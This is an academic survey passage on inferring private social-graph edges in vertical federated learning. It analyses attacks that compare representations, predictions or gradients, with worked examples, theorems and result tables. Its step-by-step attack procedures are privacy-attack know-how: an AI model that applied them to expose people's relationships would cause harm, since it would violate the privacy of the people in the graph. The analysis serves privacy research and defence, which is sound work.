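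The shop sees only H_S. The same weights apply to every customer, so an edge between Ann and Ben can affect those weights only slightly. If Ann's and Ben's rows of H_S are similar, that is mainly because they buy similar things, which the shop knew before training began. An attack on H_S is therefore close to guessing from features. The shop receives outside information about individual customers only through the gradients, and Zari and colleagues built a separate attack on them.

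These positions can overlap. An active party that also has features can compare H_G with those features and the labels, which makes it the best-placed honest-but-curious adversary.

A passive party may also know less about the project than researchers assume, although the server always knows the task. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reviews a different kind of attack, in which a participant plants hidden behaviour in the model, and finds that in practice a passive party is unlikely to know the task or even the number of classes. A shop in this position could not train a reference model for the task, as in Attack 2, because that requires some labels. It could still compare gradients or representations, because it can do so without knowing what the classes mean.

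### Choosing a threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, but an adversary who wants to identify actual friends needs one. To calculate accuracy, Zari and colleagues use the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and true positive rate R. Finding this threshold requires the true edges, so a real adversary could not do the same. Wu, Fang and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists for large sparse random graphs, but note that their result may not help anyone choose it.

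He et al. suggest that the adversary divide the distances into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each value with the nearest group average, and declare the pairs in the group with smaller distances linked. On Cora, this found 96.6% of the edges with a precision of 77.7%. On ENZYMES, a chemical graph, it declared practically every pair linked. These results come from test sets in which half of the pairs were linked, and the adversary could not assemble such a set without knowing the edges. The Cora figures imply a false positive rate of about 28%. An adversary who applied the same threshold to all pairs in Cora would wrongly declare about a million of them linked, and only 0.5% of the pairs it declared linked would be.

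The adversary can avoid this by predicting as many edges as the graph has, but it then has to know the density. An estimate of the average number of neighbours per node, such as how many friends people have on average, is enough, because a graph with n nodes and an average of k neighbours has nk/2 edges. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so a guess of four neighbours per node gives 5,416 edges, close to the true 5,278. If the adversary assumes twice as many edges as there are, at least half of its predicted edges are wrong. If it assumes half as many, it misses at least half of the true edges, but its predictions may be more reliable.

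*LinkTeller* (2021), whose adversary alters features, tested the effect of errors in the density estimate on a Twitch graph. The estimate determines how many pairs of nodes the adversary predicts are connected, but doesn't help it rank them. With an estimate of half the true density, 92.4% of the predicted edges were real, and the attack found 44.2% of all edges. With a quarter, the figures were 94.0% and 22.5%. An attack that compared the model's predictions for the nodes found practically no edges under the same estimates.

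A small part of the graph also helps, and for this purpose a few dozen edges may be enough, because the adversary is choosing a single number. The share of known edges above a threshold estimates the true positive rate, and the adversary can count directly what share of all pairs lies above it. Its precision is then

precision = true positive rate × density / share of pairs above the threshold.

Suppose that 60% of the known edges and 0.2% of all pairs in Cora score above the threshold. Since 0.14% of all pairs are edges, the adversary can estimate that about 42% of the pairs above the threshold are edges. It can repeat this calculation for stricter thresholds until it is satisfied with the precision. The estimate will be too high if the known edges are unusually easy to detect.

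Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an adversary could realistically have. Zari and colleagues assume that an adversary might well have an estimate of the graph's density. *Subgraph Federated Learning via Spectral Methods* (2025) uses the phrase "exceptionally strong, albeit unrealistic" for an attacker who knows both the probability of an edge and a matrix from the protocol. An adversary may not be able to learn the exact density, but a social network's average number of friends per user is often public or easy to guess within a factor of two.

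The same paper concludes that an attacker gains nothing useful if precision and true positive rate add up to less than 1, because guessing that every pair is connected already gives a true positive rate of 1 and a precision near 0. This test is too lenient for private relationships. An attacker who identifies only a few pairs as connected, with a precision of 90% and a true positive rate of 5%, would fall below the limit but still expose 5,000 friendships in a network with 100,000 of them.

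## Inferring relations from representations and predictions in vertical training

In the advertising example, the shop may be able to work out which customers are friends, even though the social network never sends its edges to anyone. Qiu and colleagues published the first systematic study of this risk in 2023.

Their adversary is honest-but-curious, and Li and colleagues describe it as a passive party. It trains as agreed but keeps the numbers it sees and compares them later. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, explain why vertical training makes this easy. The parties have matched their records, so an insider knows which person each vector belongs to. The insider can also keep collecting vectors after training, because no party has the whole model and the parties must exchange messages for every new prediction.

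### Three vectors to compare

Qiu and colleagues designed three attacks for adversaries with different levels of knowledge, and each attack uses a different intermediate representation. The common idea, as Li and colleagues summarise it, is that a small distance between two people's vectors points to a close relationship. Later papers describe three vectors that an adversary can compare in this way, and these probably correspond to the three attacks:

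- the adversary's own representation of each person
- the model's prediction for each person
- a substitute for the victim's representation, which the adversary reconstructs from the prediction.

The shop needs no special access to compare its own representations. But the social network's edges barely affect these vectors, so the shop mostly finds customers who buy similar things.

Predictions depend on the edges more directly, but in the basic protocol a passive party doesn't receive them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues later gave two reasons why it might receive them, in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*. The party may need the predicted probabilities to make its own decisions, and some methods for calculating each party's share of the profit rely on them. A party that sees no predictions could instead find out the labels of perhaps 1% of its customers and train a model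 on those labels and its own features. But that model would have no access to the graph, so comparing its outputs would amount to guessing from features.

### Reconstructing an encrypted representation

The social network can also encrypt its representations with homomorphic encryption, which lets other parties compute on them without being able to read them. But someone must be able to read the predictions for the model to be useful, and each prediction depends on a hidden representation. Qiu and colleagues exploit this by numerical approximation. For each person, the adversary searches for a vector that makes the trained model reproduce the observed prediction when it replaces the hidden representation.

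1. The shop records Ann's prediction p and its own representation of her, h_S.
2. It chooses a starting value for the substitute ĥ, such as a vector of zeros.
3. It feeds ĥ and h_S into the trained top model F and compares the output with p.
4. It adjusts ĥ to bring the output closer to p, and repeats this until the two match.
5. It does the same for its other customers and compares the substitutes. If Ann's and Ben's are close, it concludes that they are friends.

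One simple way to express steps 2 to 4 is to look for the vector h that minimises

‖F(h, h_S) − p‖².

This resembles ordinary training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and its input changes.

Suppose the social network represents each person by two numbers, a and b, and the shop by one number, s. The top model predicts that a person will click on the advertisement with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b + s. Ann and Ben both have a predicted probability of 0.73, so z is about 1 for both. The shop knows that s is 0 for Ann and 2 for Ben, so a + b must be 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben. A search that starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction of steepest improvement ends at (0.5, 0.5) for Ann and (−0.5, −0.5) for Ben, so their substitutes point in opposite directions even though their predictions are identical.

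The approximation has an advantage over comparing predictions because it removes the part of each prediction that the shop's own data explains, leaving an estimate of what the social network contributed.

The estimate is incomplete, though, because many vectors give the same prediction. Ann's true representation could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2), since the numbers add up to 1 in each case. If Carol has the same prediction and the same s as Ann, the search gives both women the substitute (0.5, 0.5). The shop would then consider them a perfect match, even if their true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

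Predictions from realistic models lose more information about the representation. A prediction for C classes contains only C − 1 independent numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. Zari and colleagues, who adopted the architecture of Qiu and colleagues, use representations of 16 numbers. Cora has seven classes, so a prediction gives at most six equations for 16 unknowns. The Twitch graphs have two classes, so a prediction gives only one equation. The substitute is then one of infinitely many solutions, and which one the search finds depends partly on where it starts. Starting from the same point for everyone should help, because people with similar predictions and similar purchases will then usually get similar substitutes.

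Rounding causes a further problem when predictions are confident. In the example above, z is 6.9 at a probability of 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999. If the shop sees probabilities rounded to two decimal places, both appear as 1.00, so it cannot distinguish them, although the hidden vectors may be quite different.

The approximation also cannot add information about edges. The shop computes each substitute from the prediction, its own data and the top model, so any information about a friendship in the substitute was already in those three, although the calculation can make it easier to find.

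The shop must also be able to run the top model on vectors of its choice. In split learning the server has the top model, so a passive party would need a copy of it or the server's help, which is a demanding requirement for an adversary that otherwise only follows the protocol. This requirement does not apply in what Yu and colleagues call aggregate vertical federated learning, where the final step has no trainable weights. If each of two companies contributes a single number and the model adds them and converts the sum into a probability, the shop can convert the probability back into the sum and subtract its own number to get the social network's number exactly, without a search.

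### How well the attacks work

Qiu and colleagues tested their attacks on four real-world datasets and report that the AUC can exceed 0.90. This is a best case, so it doesn't indicate how well an adversary with less knowledge would do. Two of the datasets were probably Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers, since Zari and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues' paper when discussing how sparse these graphs' features are. Amazon Computers, which is similar to Photo, has 13,752 products in ten categories and 245,861 edges.

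On Photo, an AUC of 0.90 would be only moderately better than guessing that all products in the same category are linked, which would give an AUC of about 0.83. According to Zari and colleagues, 83% of Photo's edges join products in the same category, and their figures imply that about 16% of all pairs do. As on Cora, false alarms would also be a problem. An attack with an AUC of 0.90 could flag 2.9 million unlinked pairs along with 107,000 real edges.

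Zari and colleagues compared attacks that use predictions or the adversary's own representations with an attack that uses the adversary's raw features. The table shows the percentage of pairs each attack judged correctly when the adversary had half of the features. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Graph | Own features | Own representations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 63.6 | 67.6 | 81.8 |
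| Cora | 71.3 | 65.8 | 80.1 |
| Amazon Computers | 63.8 | 66.5 | 78.8 |
| Citeseer | 82.7 | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| Twitch DE | 56.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Twitch EN | 54.4 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Twitch FR | 56.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 |

The figures for representations and predictions come from the point in training when the attack worked best, which a real adversary could not identify without knowing the edges. Even so, the adversary's own representations often work worse than its raw features, by nine percentage points on Citeseer. This may be because the bottom model compresses about 1,850 features into 16 numbers and discards details that would help to recognise related papers. On the two Amazon graphs, training improves the comparison slightly.

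Two further results suggest that this attack mainly detects similarity in the adversary's own data. Its AUC rises as the adversary's share of the features grows from 10% to 90%. It also performs modestly in the first training epochs, before the bottom model has learned to extract anything useful from the features.

Predictions give much better results on Photo, Cora and Computers, but this is not strong evidence that they reveal individual edges, because a well-trained model gives nodes with the same label similar predictions whether or not an edge joins them. Zari and colleagues prove that with two classes, comparing predictions can be equivalent to comparing labels. If the model gives every node's true class a probability of at least about 63%, a threshold of 0.87 on the cosine similarity between predictions separates the pairs with equal labels from all others.

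Suppose the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for Ann, (0.7, 0.3) for Ben and (0.2, 0.8) for Carol, and gives the larger probability to the true class each time. The cosine similarity is 0.96 between Ann and Ben and 0.35 between Ann and Carol. The adversary infers that Ann and Ben are friends because they have the same label, and would infer this even if they had never met.

The experiments support this. On Photo, Cora and Computers, attacking the predictions gives an accuracy within two percentage points of simply matching the true labels. The active party already has the labels, so it gains almost nothing from comparing predictions on these graphs. A passive party gains more because it can infer most of the labels from the predictions. The title of Qiu and colleagues' paper, *Your Labels are Selling You Out*, also points to labels as the source of the leak.

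On the Twitch graphs, neither attack does much better than random guessing. Whether a streamer uses explicit language has little to do with who follows whom, and the model also predicts it less accurately. The high scores all come from graphs without links between people, so they may overstate how easily a shop could identify friendships. The shop's attack would probably work better if the companies trained a model to predict something friends usually have in common, such as where they live.

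### Defences that Qiu and colleagues considered

Qiu and colleagues also tested possible defences and found that they had limited effect. Zari and colleagues report that one defence, disturbing the victim's representations, even strengthened the attack on the adversary's own representations.

This probably happens because the top model relies more on the shop's vectors when the social network's vectors become less reliable. Training then pushes the shop's bottom model to extract more information about the labels from its customers' purchases. Customers with the same label get more similar vectors, and since linked people often have the same label, the shop's guesses improve.

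Zari and colleagues speculate that this explains a similar result of their own. When they added noise to the edges of Cora before training, the accuracy of the attack on the adversary's own representations rose from 65.8% to 76.9%. If the attack depended on traces of the real edges, hiding many of those edges should have weakened it.

Another option is to give parties only the predicted class instead of all the probabilities, or to limit the information in the representations they share. Zari (2025), in *Machine Learning and Privacy Protection*, cites Qiu and colleagues for both ideas. Releasing only the class would make the approximation much less precise. In the example with Ann, the shop would learn that z is above 0, rather than that it is about 1, so a far larger range of substitutes would fit. But people with the same predicted class would still be easy to identify, so Zari considers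 the protection limited.

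## Why similar representations reveal edges

The advertising firm is in a better position than the shop, because it receives the representations that the social network computes from its edges. The simplest way to use them is to measure how similar two people's vectors are and to declare an edge if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

Â_uv = 1 if cos(h_u, h_v) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here h_u and h_v are the representations of nodes u and v, and Â_uv is the adversary's guess at the entry of the adjacency matrix. Attack 0 of He and colleagues applies a similar method to predictions. In *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, Wu and colleagues call the method a similarity-based edge reconstruction attack and prove when it succeeds and when it fails.

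### Four people in a row

Suppose a knows b, b knows c, and c knows d, and there are no other friendships. The four have nothing in common, so their feature vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. The model has one layer, which averages each person's vector with those of their friends:

- a: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)
- b: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)
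- c: (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- d: (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2)

The dot product of the vectors of a and b is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Their lengths are 1/√2 and 1/√3, so the cosine similarity is √6/3, or 0.82. The table gives the similarity of every pair after this layer and after a second layer that averages the results again.

| Pair | Friends? | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| b, c | yes | 0.67 | 0.81 |
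| c, d | yes | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| a, c | no | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| b, d | no | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| a, d | no | 0 | 0.37 |

After one layer, a similarity threshold of 0.5 recovers the graph exactly, although no two people have similar features. The attack also passes the counterfactual test, because without the edge between b and c, their vectors would be (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and their similarity would fall from 0.67 to 0.

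After two layers, a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly link a with c and b with d. A threshold of 0.7 still works, but the gap between the least similar connected pair and the most similar unconnected pair has narrowed from 0.26 to 0.19. Each further layer makes the four vectors more alike, an effect known as oversmoothing, until they are almost identical.

For one layer of averaging and features at right angles, there is a simple formula. Let u's circle consist of u and all of u's friends, let m_u be the number of people in it, and let c_uv be the number of people who belong to both u's and v's circles. Then

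cos(h_u, h_v) = c_uv / √(m_u m_v).

c_uv is the number of mutual friends u and v have, plus two if they are friends themselves, because each then belongs to both circles. An edge therefore raises the count by as much as two mutual friends would.

This can defeat the attack even on a tiny graph. If a and d also become friends, the chain turns into a square. Everyone's circle now has three members, and any two circles share exactly two, so all six pairs score 2/3 and no threshold can separate the four edges from the two non-edges. The score of a and b would drop to 0 without their friendship, but a and c also score 2/3 because they have two mutual friends.

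The attack in effect measures how much two nodes' neighbourhoods overlap. It finds edges when linked nodes have overlapping neighbourhoods and most unlinked pairs do not. Spectral embeddings, which describe nodes by eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, can reveal edges for related reasons.

### A guarantee for sparse random graphs

Wu and colleagues assume the adversary is an honest-but-curious active party, like the advertising firm, which receives the representations but not the features or the model's weights. It can store the vectors from many steps and compare them all, both during training and when the finished model makes predictions.

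The first theorem concerns random graphs in which every edge appears independently of the others. Each node has d features, which are random numbers from a normal distribution and whose similarity says nothing about the edges. The model is a graph neural network without the non-linear function σ. With D defined as before, its L layers compute

H = (D^(−1)(A + I))^L X W,

which means averaging L times, as in the example, and then multiplying by a weight matrix W. For a graph with n nodes, the theorem has three conditions, in which C₁ and C₂ are constants that the paper leaves unspecified.

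- Each node has fewer than C₁ log n neighbours on average, so the graph is sparse.
- The number of features d is much larger than (C₂ log n)^(6L+2) · log n.
- The weights don't distort angles too much. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W, then κ² must be at most √(d / log n) / (8 (C₂ log n)^(3L)).

Under these conditions there is a threshold at which, with probability at least 1 − 2/n², the attack finds every edge and has a false positive rate of at most (C₂ log n)^(2L)/n. The AUC is then at least 1 minus this rate, so it approaches 1 as the graph grows.

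The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so two averages are similar only if they include some of the same people's features. The averages of linked nodes always do, and because the graph is sparse, each average covers few people and the shared part is large enough to detect. Most unlinked pairs have no one in common within L steps, so their similarity is close to 0.

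Wu and colleagues describe the result as almost perfect reconstruction of large sparse graphs, which is true of the AUC, but the guarantee is much weaker for precision. There are about n²/2 unlinked pairs, so the bound allows about n(C₂ log n)^(2L)/2 false positives, while the graph has at most about n · C₁ log n/2 edges. Even with one layer, the number of false positives allowed grows faster than the number of edges.

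Friends of friends account for most of these false alarms. In the proof, two linked people score above the threshold because their averages include at least one person in common, which is also true of two people with a mutual friend. At the theorem's threshold, a one-layer attack therefore also flags all friends of friends. In a random graph of 1,000 people with about 7 friends each (log n), a person has nearly 50 friends of friends, so only about one in eight flagged pairs would actually be linked.

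A higher threshold should work better, because friends of friends in a sparse random graph usually have only one mutual friend, while an edge between two people adds two to the number of people their circles share. But the score also depends on how many friends people have, so an unlinked pair can score higher than a linked one. By the formula above, two linked people with circles of 16 and no mutual friends score 2/16, or 0.13, while two unlinked people with circles of four and one mutual friend score 0.25.

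### How far the theorem is from practice

The condition on d requires far more features than any real model has. For a graph the size of Cora, log n is 7.9, so even with C₂ = 1, a one-layer model would need many more than 100 million features, and a two-layer model many more than 10 trillion. The experiments on real graphs use representations of 128 numbers. The bound on false positives is also uninformative for a two-layer model on Cora, because it is above 100%. With C₂ = 1, it falls below 1% only once a graph has about six million nodes.

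Wu and colleagues attribute the condition on d, the number of features, to their method of proof, and they confirmed in simulations that the attack works under milder conditions. They generated random graphs of 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes with log n neighbours per node on average, and varied d from 4 to 2,048 and the number of layers from 1 to 10. The attack recovered nearly all edges only when d was large and the model had few layers. The number of features mattered more than the number of layers, even though the features were unrelated to the edges.

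The cosine similarity of two unrelated random vectors of d numbers typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for 2,048 numbers, 0.09 for 128 and 0.25 for 16. In the example with four people, the least similar connected pair scored only 0.26 higher than the most similar unconnected pair, so random similarity of 0.25 could easily reverse their order. Short representations, such as the 16 numbers in the experiments of Zari and colleagues, may therefore be harder to attack in this way, though real features and trained weights are not random. Noise added to the averages could also reverse the order, which makes it a possible defence.

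The weights also affect the attack. When Wu and colleagues replaced the identity matrix with a product of random weight matrices, one for each layer, the attack became less successful, especially for small d. Such a product stretches some directions and nearly eliminates others, so perpendicular vectors can end up pointing the same way.

### Dense communities hide single edges

The second theorem shows where the attack fails. It uses a stochastic block model, a random graph with K groups of equal size. Two members of the same group are linked with probability p, and two members of different groups with probability q. Importantly, p stays constant as the graph grows, so each member is linked to a fixed share of their group instead of a small number of people. There are again many random features, and W is the identity matrix.

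For any threshold, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², at least one of three statements is then true:

- the false positive rate is at least (1 − p)/(2K) and the share of missed edges is at least q/2
- the false positive rate is at least (1 − p)/(2K) + (1 − q)/2
- the share of missed edges is at least p/(2K) + q/2.

None of these limits shrinks as n increases, so the attack keeps making errors however large the graph is.

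In a network of 1,000 people in three groups, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.05 (values that Wu and colleagues also used in simulations), each person has about 100 friends in their own group and 33 in the others. After one layer, the similarity of two people again depends on their mutual friends. Two members of the same group share about 32 friends and members of different groups about 11, which gives similarities of roughly 0.24 and 0.08. The adversary can easily tell these two cases apart.

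A friendship adds only two to the count, while the number of mutual friends varies by about five between pairs by chance. The adversary therefore learns who belongs to the same group, but hardly anything about who is friends with whom inside it. If it declares all pairs within groups linked, it finds 75% of the edges with a false positive rate of 27%, a precision of 30% (equal to p) and an AUC of 0.74. Wu and colleagues also interpret the theorem as a case in which the attack reveals only population-level relations.

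In simulations, the attack failed to get past this barrier over a wide range of depths and numbers of features. It succeeded more when 100 people were divided into more groups. This fits the theorem, because more groups mean fewer friends per person and a sparser graph.

The theorem only limits attacks that compare similarities, so a different attack could still find the edges. In a one-layer linear model with at least as many random features as nodes, an adversary who knew X and an invertible W could solve for the averaging matrix and read every edge from it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether an adversary without this knowledge could also succeed on dense graphs.

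The same problem appears in a milder form when an existing link attack is tested only on pairs from the same class. Ding and colleagues found that this lowered the attack's AUC, for example from 0.913 to 0.826 on Amazon Computers. Real classes are much less dense than the groups in the theorem, so the attack can still partly distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones within a class.

### Results on eight real graphs

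Wu and colleagues tested the attack on eight real graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon consist of Wikipedia pages and the links between them, and Actor connects actors whose names appear on the same Wikipedia page. Products, with 1.6 million Amazon products, and Reddit, with 233,000 posts, are much larger. The attacked model is a graph convolutional network whose representations have 128 numbers. The table shows the AUC of the attack and the AUC from comparing features directly.

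| Graph | Edges joining equal labels | Features only | Untrained, 2 layers | Trained, 2 layers | Trained, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 22% | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.774 |
| Chameleon | 23% | 0.552 | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| Actor | 22% | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Cora | 81% | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 0.874 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Pubmed | 80% | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.926 |
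| Products | 9% | 0.520 | 0.996 | 0.945 | 0.984 |
| Reddit | 76% | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.950 |

On the Squirrel and Actor datasets, linked nodes have slightly less similar features than unlinked ones, so an adversary who compared features would do worse than chance. Comparing representations still gives an AUC of nearly 0.8, so the attack does not require homophily.

The results for untrained models are the best evidence that the attack extracts information about the graph. These models have random weights, so they can't have learned which features or labels usually go with an edge. Almost all the information in their representations that isn't already in the features must come from message passing along the real edges. These experiments don't show how much comes from the edge being inferred and how much from mutual neighbours, because nobody deleted single edges and repeated the attack.

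In vertical training, the first representations that the social network sends come from an untrained model, and they may be the most revealing. The advertising firm could save them from the first pass over the data and attack the graph before the model has learned anything useful, so ending the training early would not prevent the attack.

Training made the attack on the two-layer network less successful on all eight graphs, most clearly on Pubmed, where the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.892. Wu and colleagues suggest that training makes the weight matrices worse conditioned (a larger κ). Another possible reason is that the model learns to give nodes with the same label similar vectors even when no edge joins them, so the attack infers more edges that don't exist.

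The effect of depth is less consistent than the theorem suggests. Going from two to five layers never helped the attack on untrained networks. On trained networks, the extra layers weakened the attack slightly on six graphs but raised its AUC by three to four percentage points on Pubmed and Products, so a company could not rely on a deeper model to protect its edges.

The type of network also matters. On Actor, the AUC was 0.785 for the trained two-layer graph convolutional network, 0.664 for a graph attention network and 0.599 for the linear model from the theorem. On Cora, the AUC was above 0.9 for all five types Wu and colleagues tested. The linear model often follows the same pattern as the others, but it can greatly understate how much a standard network leaks.

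Wu and colleagues conclude that sparsity matters more than homophily, but the results on these eight graphs don't clearly support this. Actor has about as many edges per node as Cora, yet the attack works much better on Cora. Products averages 168 neighbours per node, far more than log n, which is 14, and the attack still reaches 0.945. A better explanation may be how much more often linked nodes have mutual neighbours than unlinked nodes do. In Products, items that customers buy together tend to form small clusters, where an edge between two nodes and their mutual neighbours both raise the nodes' similarity.

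Wu and colleagues report only the AUC and an error score that adds the false positive rate to the share of real edges missed. Neither metric accounts for how rare edges are, so the results don't show what fraction of the edges an adversary predicts would be real.

### Graphs in which linked nodes differ

In some graphs, most edges join nodes with different labels. This is called heterophily, the opposite of homophily. In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou and colleagues study three graphs of linked web pages (Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin), with between 183 and 251 pages each. Only 9% to 19% of their links join pages with the same label.

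The attacked models are a graph convolutional network and GPR-GNN, both with two layers and 16 numbers per hidden layer. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, which makes it better suited to heterophily. The adversary scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors, which, unlike cosine similarity, also depends on the vectors' lengths. The table shows the AUC, with Cora for comparison.

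| What the adversary compares | Texas | Cornell | Wisconsin | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.561 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.781 |
| True labels | 0.347 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.815 |
| Hidden layers, graph convolutional network | 0.353 | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.766 |
| Predictions, graph convolutional network | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.572 | 0.712 |
| Hidden layers, GPR-GNN | 0.757 | 0.493 | 0.433 | 0.663 |
| Predictions, GPR-GNN | 0.660 | 0.448 | 0.407 | 0.500 |

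On Texas and Cornell, the attack on the graph convolutional network does much worse than chance because linked pages usually have less similar vectors than unlinked pages. The representations can still reveal edges, since an adversary who knew this could predict links between the least similar pairs instead, which would turn an AUC of 0.270 into 0.730. The adversary would only need to know that links tend to join different kinds of pages, which may be common knowledge. On a university's website, for example, course pages usually link to the people who teach the course.

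Zhou and colleagues suggest that averaging over neighbours with different labels makes linked and unlinked pairs harder to tell apart. This would explain an AUC near 0.5, but not one far below it. Training on the labels probably lowers it further. The figures for Texas imply that about 44% of unlinked pairs share a label, against 13% of linked pairs. A model trained to predict labels gives pages with the same label similar vectors, and most such pairs are unlinked. Training therefore counteracts the similarity that averaging creates between linked pages.

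If so, the reversed attack on Texas is mostly a guess based on labels. Reversing a comparison of the true labels would give an AUC of 0.653, and reversing a comparison of the hidden layers gives 0.647.

Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on Squirrel, Chameleon and Actor, where only about a fifth of the edges join nodes with the same label. This seems to contradict the results above, but the two papers used different graphs, similarity measures and representation lengths. Even on Cora, which both papers used, Wu and colleagues reached 0.978 with a trained two-layer network, and Zhou and colleagues only 0.766. The weaker results on the web pages may therefore be partly due to the attack. Running the cosine attack on Texas and Cornell with representations of 128 numbers would help to settle this.

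How exposed a graph's edges are also depends on the model, so a company can't judge the risk from its graph alone. With GPR-GNN, the AUC for the hidden layers rises from 0.353 to 0.757 on Texas but falls from 0.760 to 0.512 on Citeseer.

An adversary can do better if it knows the features and the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues developed an attack for this case, MC-GRA, which searches for a graph that would produce the observed numbers:

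1. The adversary starts with a guess at the probability of an edge for every pair of nodes.
2. It draws a graph from these probabilities and runs the victim's model on it.
3. It measures how closely the resulting representations and predictions correspond to the ones it observed, layer by layer.
4. It adjusts the probabilities to improve the match and to bring them closer to 0 or 1, and repeats the process 1,500 times.

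A variant, MC-GRA+, also favours edges between nodes with different predicted labels. Using the features and hidden layers of the graph convolutional network, these attacks reached an AUC of 0.752 on Texas, 0.697 on Cornell and 0.835 on Wisconsin. Averaging the similarity scores from the same two sources gave 0.574, 0.381 and 0.654.

The attack also works without the hidden layers, so its success alone doesn't show that they contain edges which a comparison of similarities misses. Given only the features, the true labels and the weights, it reached 0.763 on Texas, 0.646 on Cornell and 0.773 on Wisconsin. The hidden layers seem to add five or six percentage points on two of the graphs and nothing on Texas. Much of the improvement over that comparison comes from finding a graph that would help the model predict the right labels, which is closer to an informed guess than to reading edges from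 the representations.

The attack also requires access that the advertising firm doesn't have, because the social network doesn't share its features or its model's weights. A client in horizontal training knows the weights, but it would still need the other client's features and either that client's labels or its representations.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that a useful model can't avoid leaking something about a graph whose edges depend on labels. The theorem applies to a stochastic block model without node features. Let α be the probability that two random nodes have the same label. If the representations preserve everything that the graph reveals about the labels, they must contain at least

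2α(1 − α)(p − q)²

nats of information about the graph, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Because the difference between p and q is squared, the direction doesn't matter. A graph that links 3% of pairs with equal labels and 1% of other pairs has the same minimum as one with these percentages reversed. This unavoidable part concerns how likely people with certain labels are to be linked, so it helps an adversary guess edges without telling it which particular pairs have one.

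## Inferring relations from gradients and labels

In the advertising example, the shop's only outside information about individual customers comes from the gradients the advertising firm sends it. In December 2024, Zari and colleagues presented an attack that uses such gradients to infer edges, which earlier attacks on vertical training had not tried.

### Comparing gradients

The adversary is an honest-but-curious passive party without the graph. It needs no labels, no predictions and no known edges.

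1. At each training step, the shop saves the gradient of 16 numbers that it receives for every customer in the batch.
2. The shop computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of customers.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold τ, the shop concludes that the two are friends.

Zari and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and Chebyshev distance (the largest difference between two vectors in any one entry), but cosine similarity worked better.

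*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that the firm cannot simply average or shuffle these gradients before sending them, because each one is for a different person's representation and the shop needs to know which is which to update its model correctly.

### What the gradients reveal with two classes

Zari and colleagues explain the attack with a small example. Suppose the label Y_i is 1 if person i clicked on the advertisement and 0 otherwise, and the top model has a single layer:

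Ŷ_i = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)), with z_i = w_G · H_G,i + w_S · H_S,i + b.

Ŷ_i is the predicted probability of a click, H_G,i and H_S,i are the social network's and the shop's representations of person i, and w_G, w_S and b are learned weights. The loss for this person is

L_i = −Y_i log Ŷ_i − (1 − Y_i) log(1 − Ŷ_i).

The derivative of L_i with respect to Ŷ_i is (Ŷ_i − Y_i) / (Ŷ_i(1 − Ŷ_i)), and the derivative of Ŷ_i with respect to z_i is Ŷ_i(1 − Ŷ_i). Multiplied together, they give Ŷ_i − Y_i. Since z_i changes with H_S,i at the rate w_S, the shop receives

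∂L/∂H_S,i = (Ŷ_i − Y_i) w_S.

Every customer's gradient is therefore the same vector w_S times a single number. A predicted probability is between 0 and 1, so this number is negative for everyone who clicked and positive for everyone who didn't. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ.

For example, let w_S be (2, −1). Ann and Ben clicked, and Carol did not. The model predicted click probabilities of 0.7 for Ann, 0.4 for Ben and 0.7 for Carol. Ann's gradient is (−0.6, 0.3), Ben's is (−1.2, 0.6) and Carol's is (1.4, −0.7). Ann's and Ben's gradients have a similarity of 1, although the model made different predictions for the two people. Ann's and Carol's gradients have a similarity of −1, although the model made the same prediction for both.

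The attack in this example reveals only labels. A friendship between Ann and Ben can change their predictions and, slightly, the model's weights. These changes can lengthen or shorten their gradients, or rotate them all together, but the similarity stays at 1. It would still be 1 if the social network deleted its entire graph and the companies trained again, so by the counterfactual test the attack reveals nothing about any edge.

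The shop has learned which customers have the same label, which was also supposed to be secret. The labels belong to the advertising firm, and an adversary may want the labels themselves, as in *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs*. To infer friendships from labels, the shop has to assume that people with the same label are more likely to know each other.

The shop also can't rank its guesses, because all pairs with matching labels tie at a similarity of 1. Knowing the graph's density therefore wouldn't help it pick out the most likely friends.

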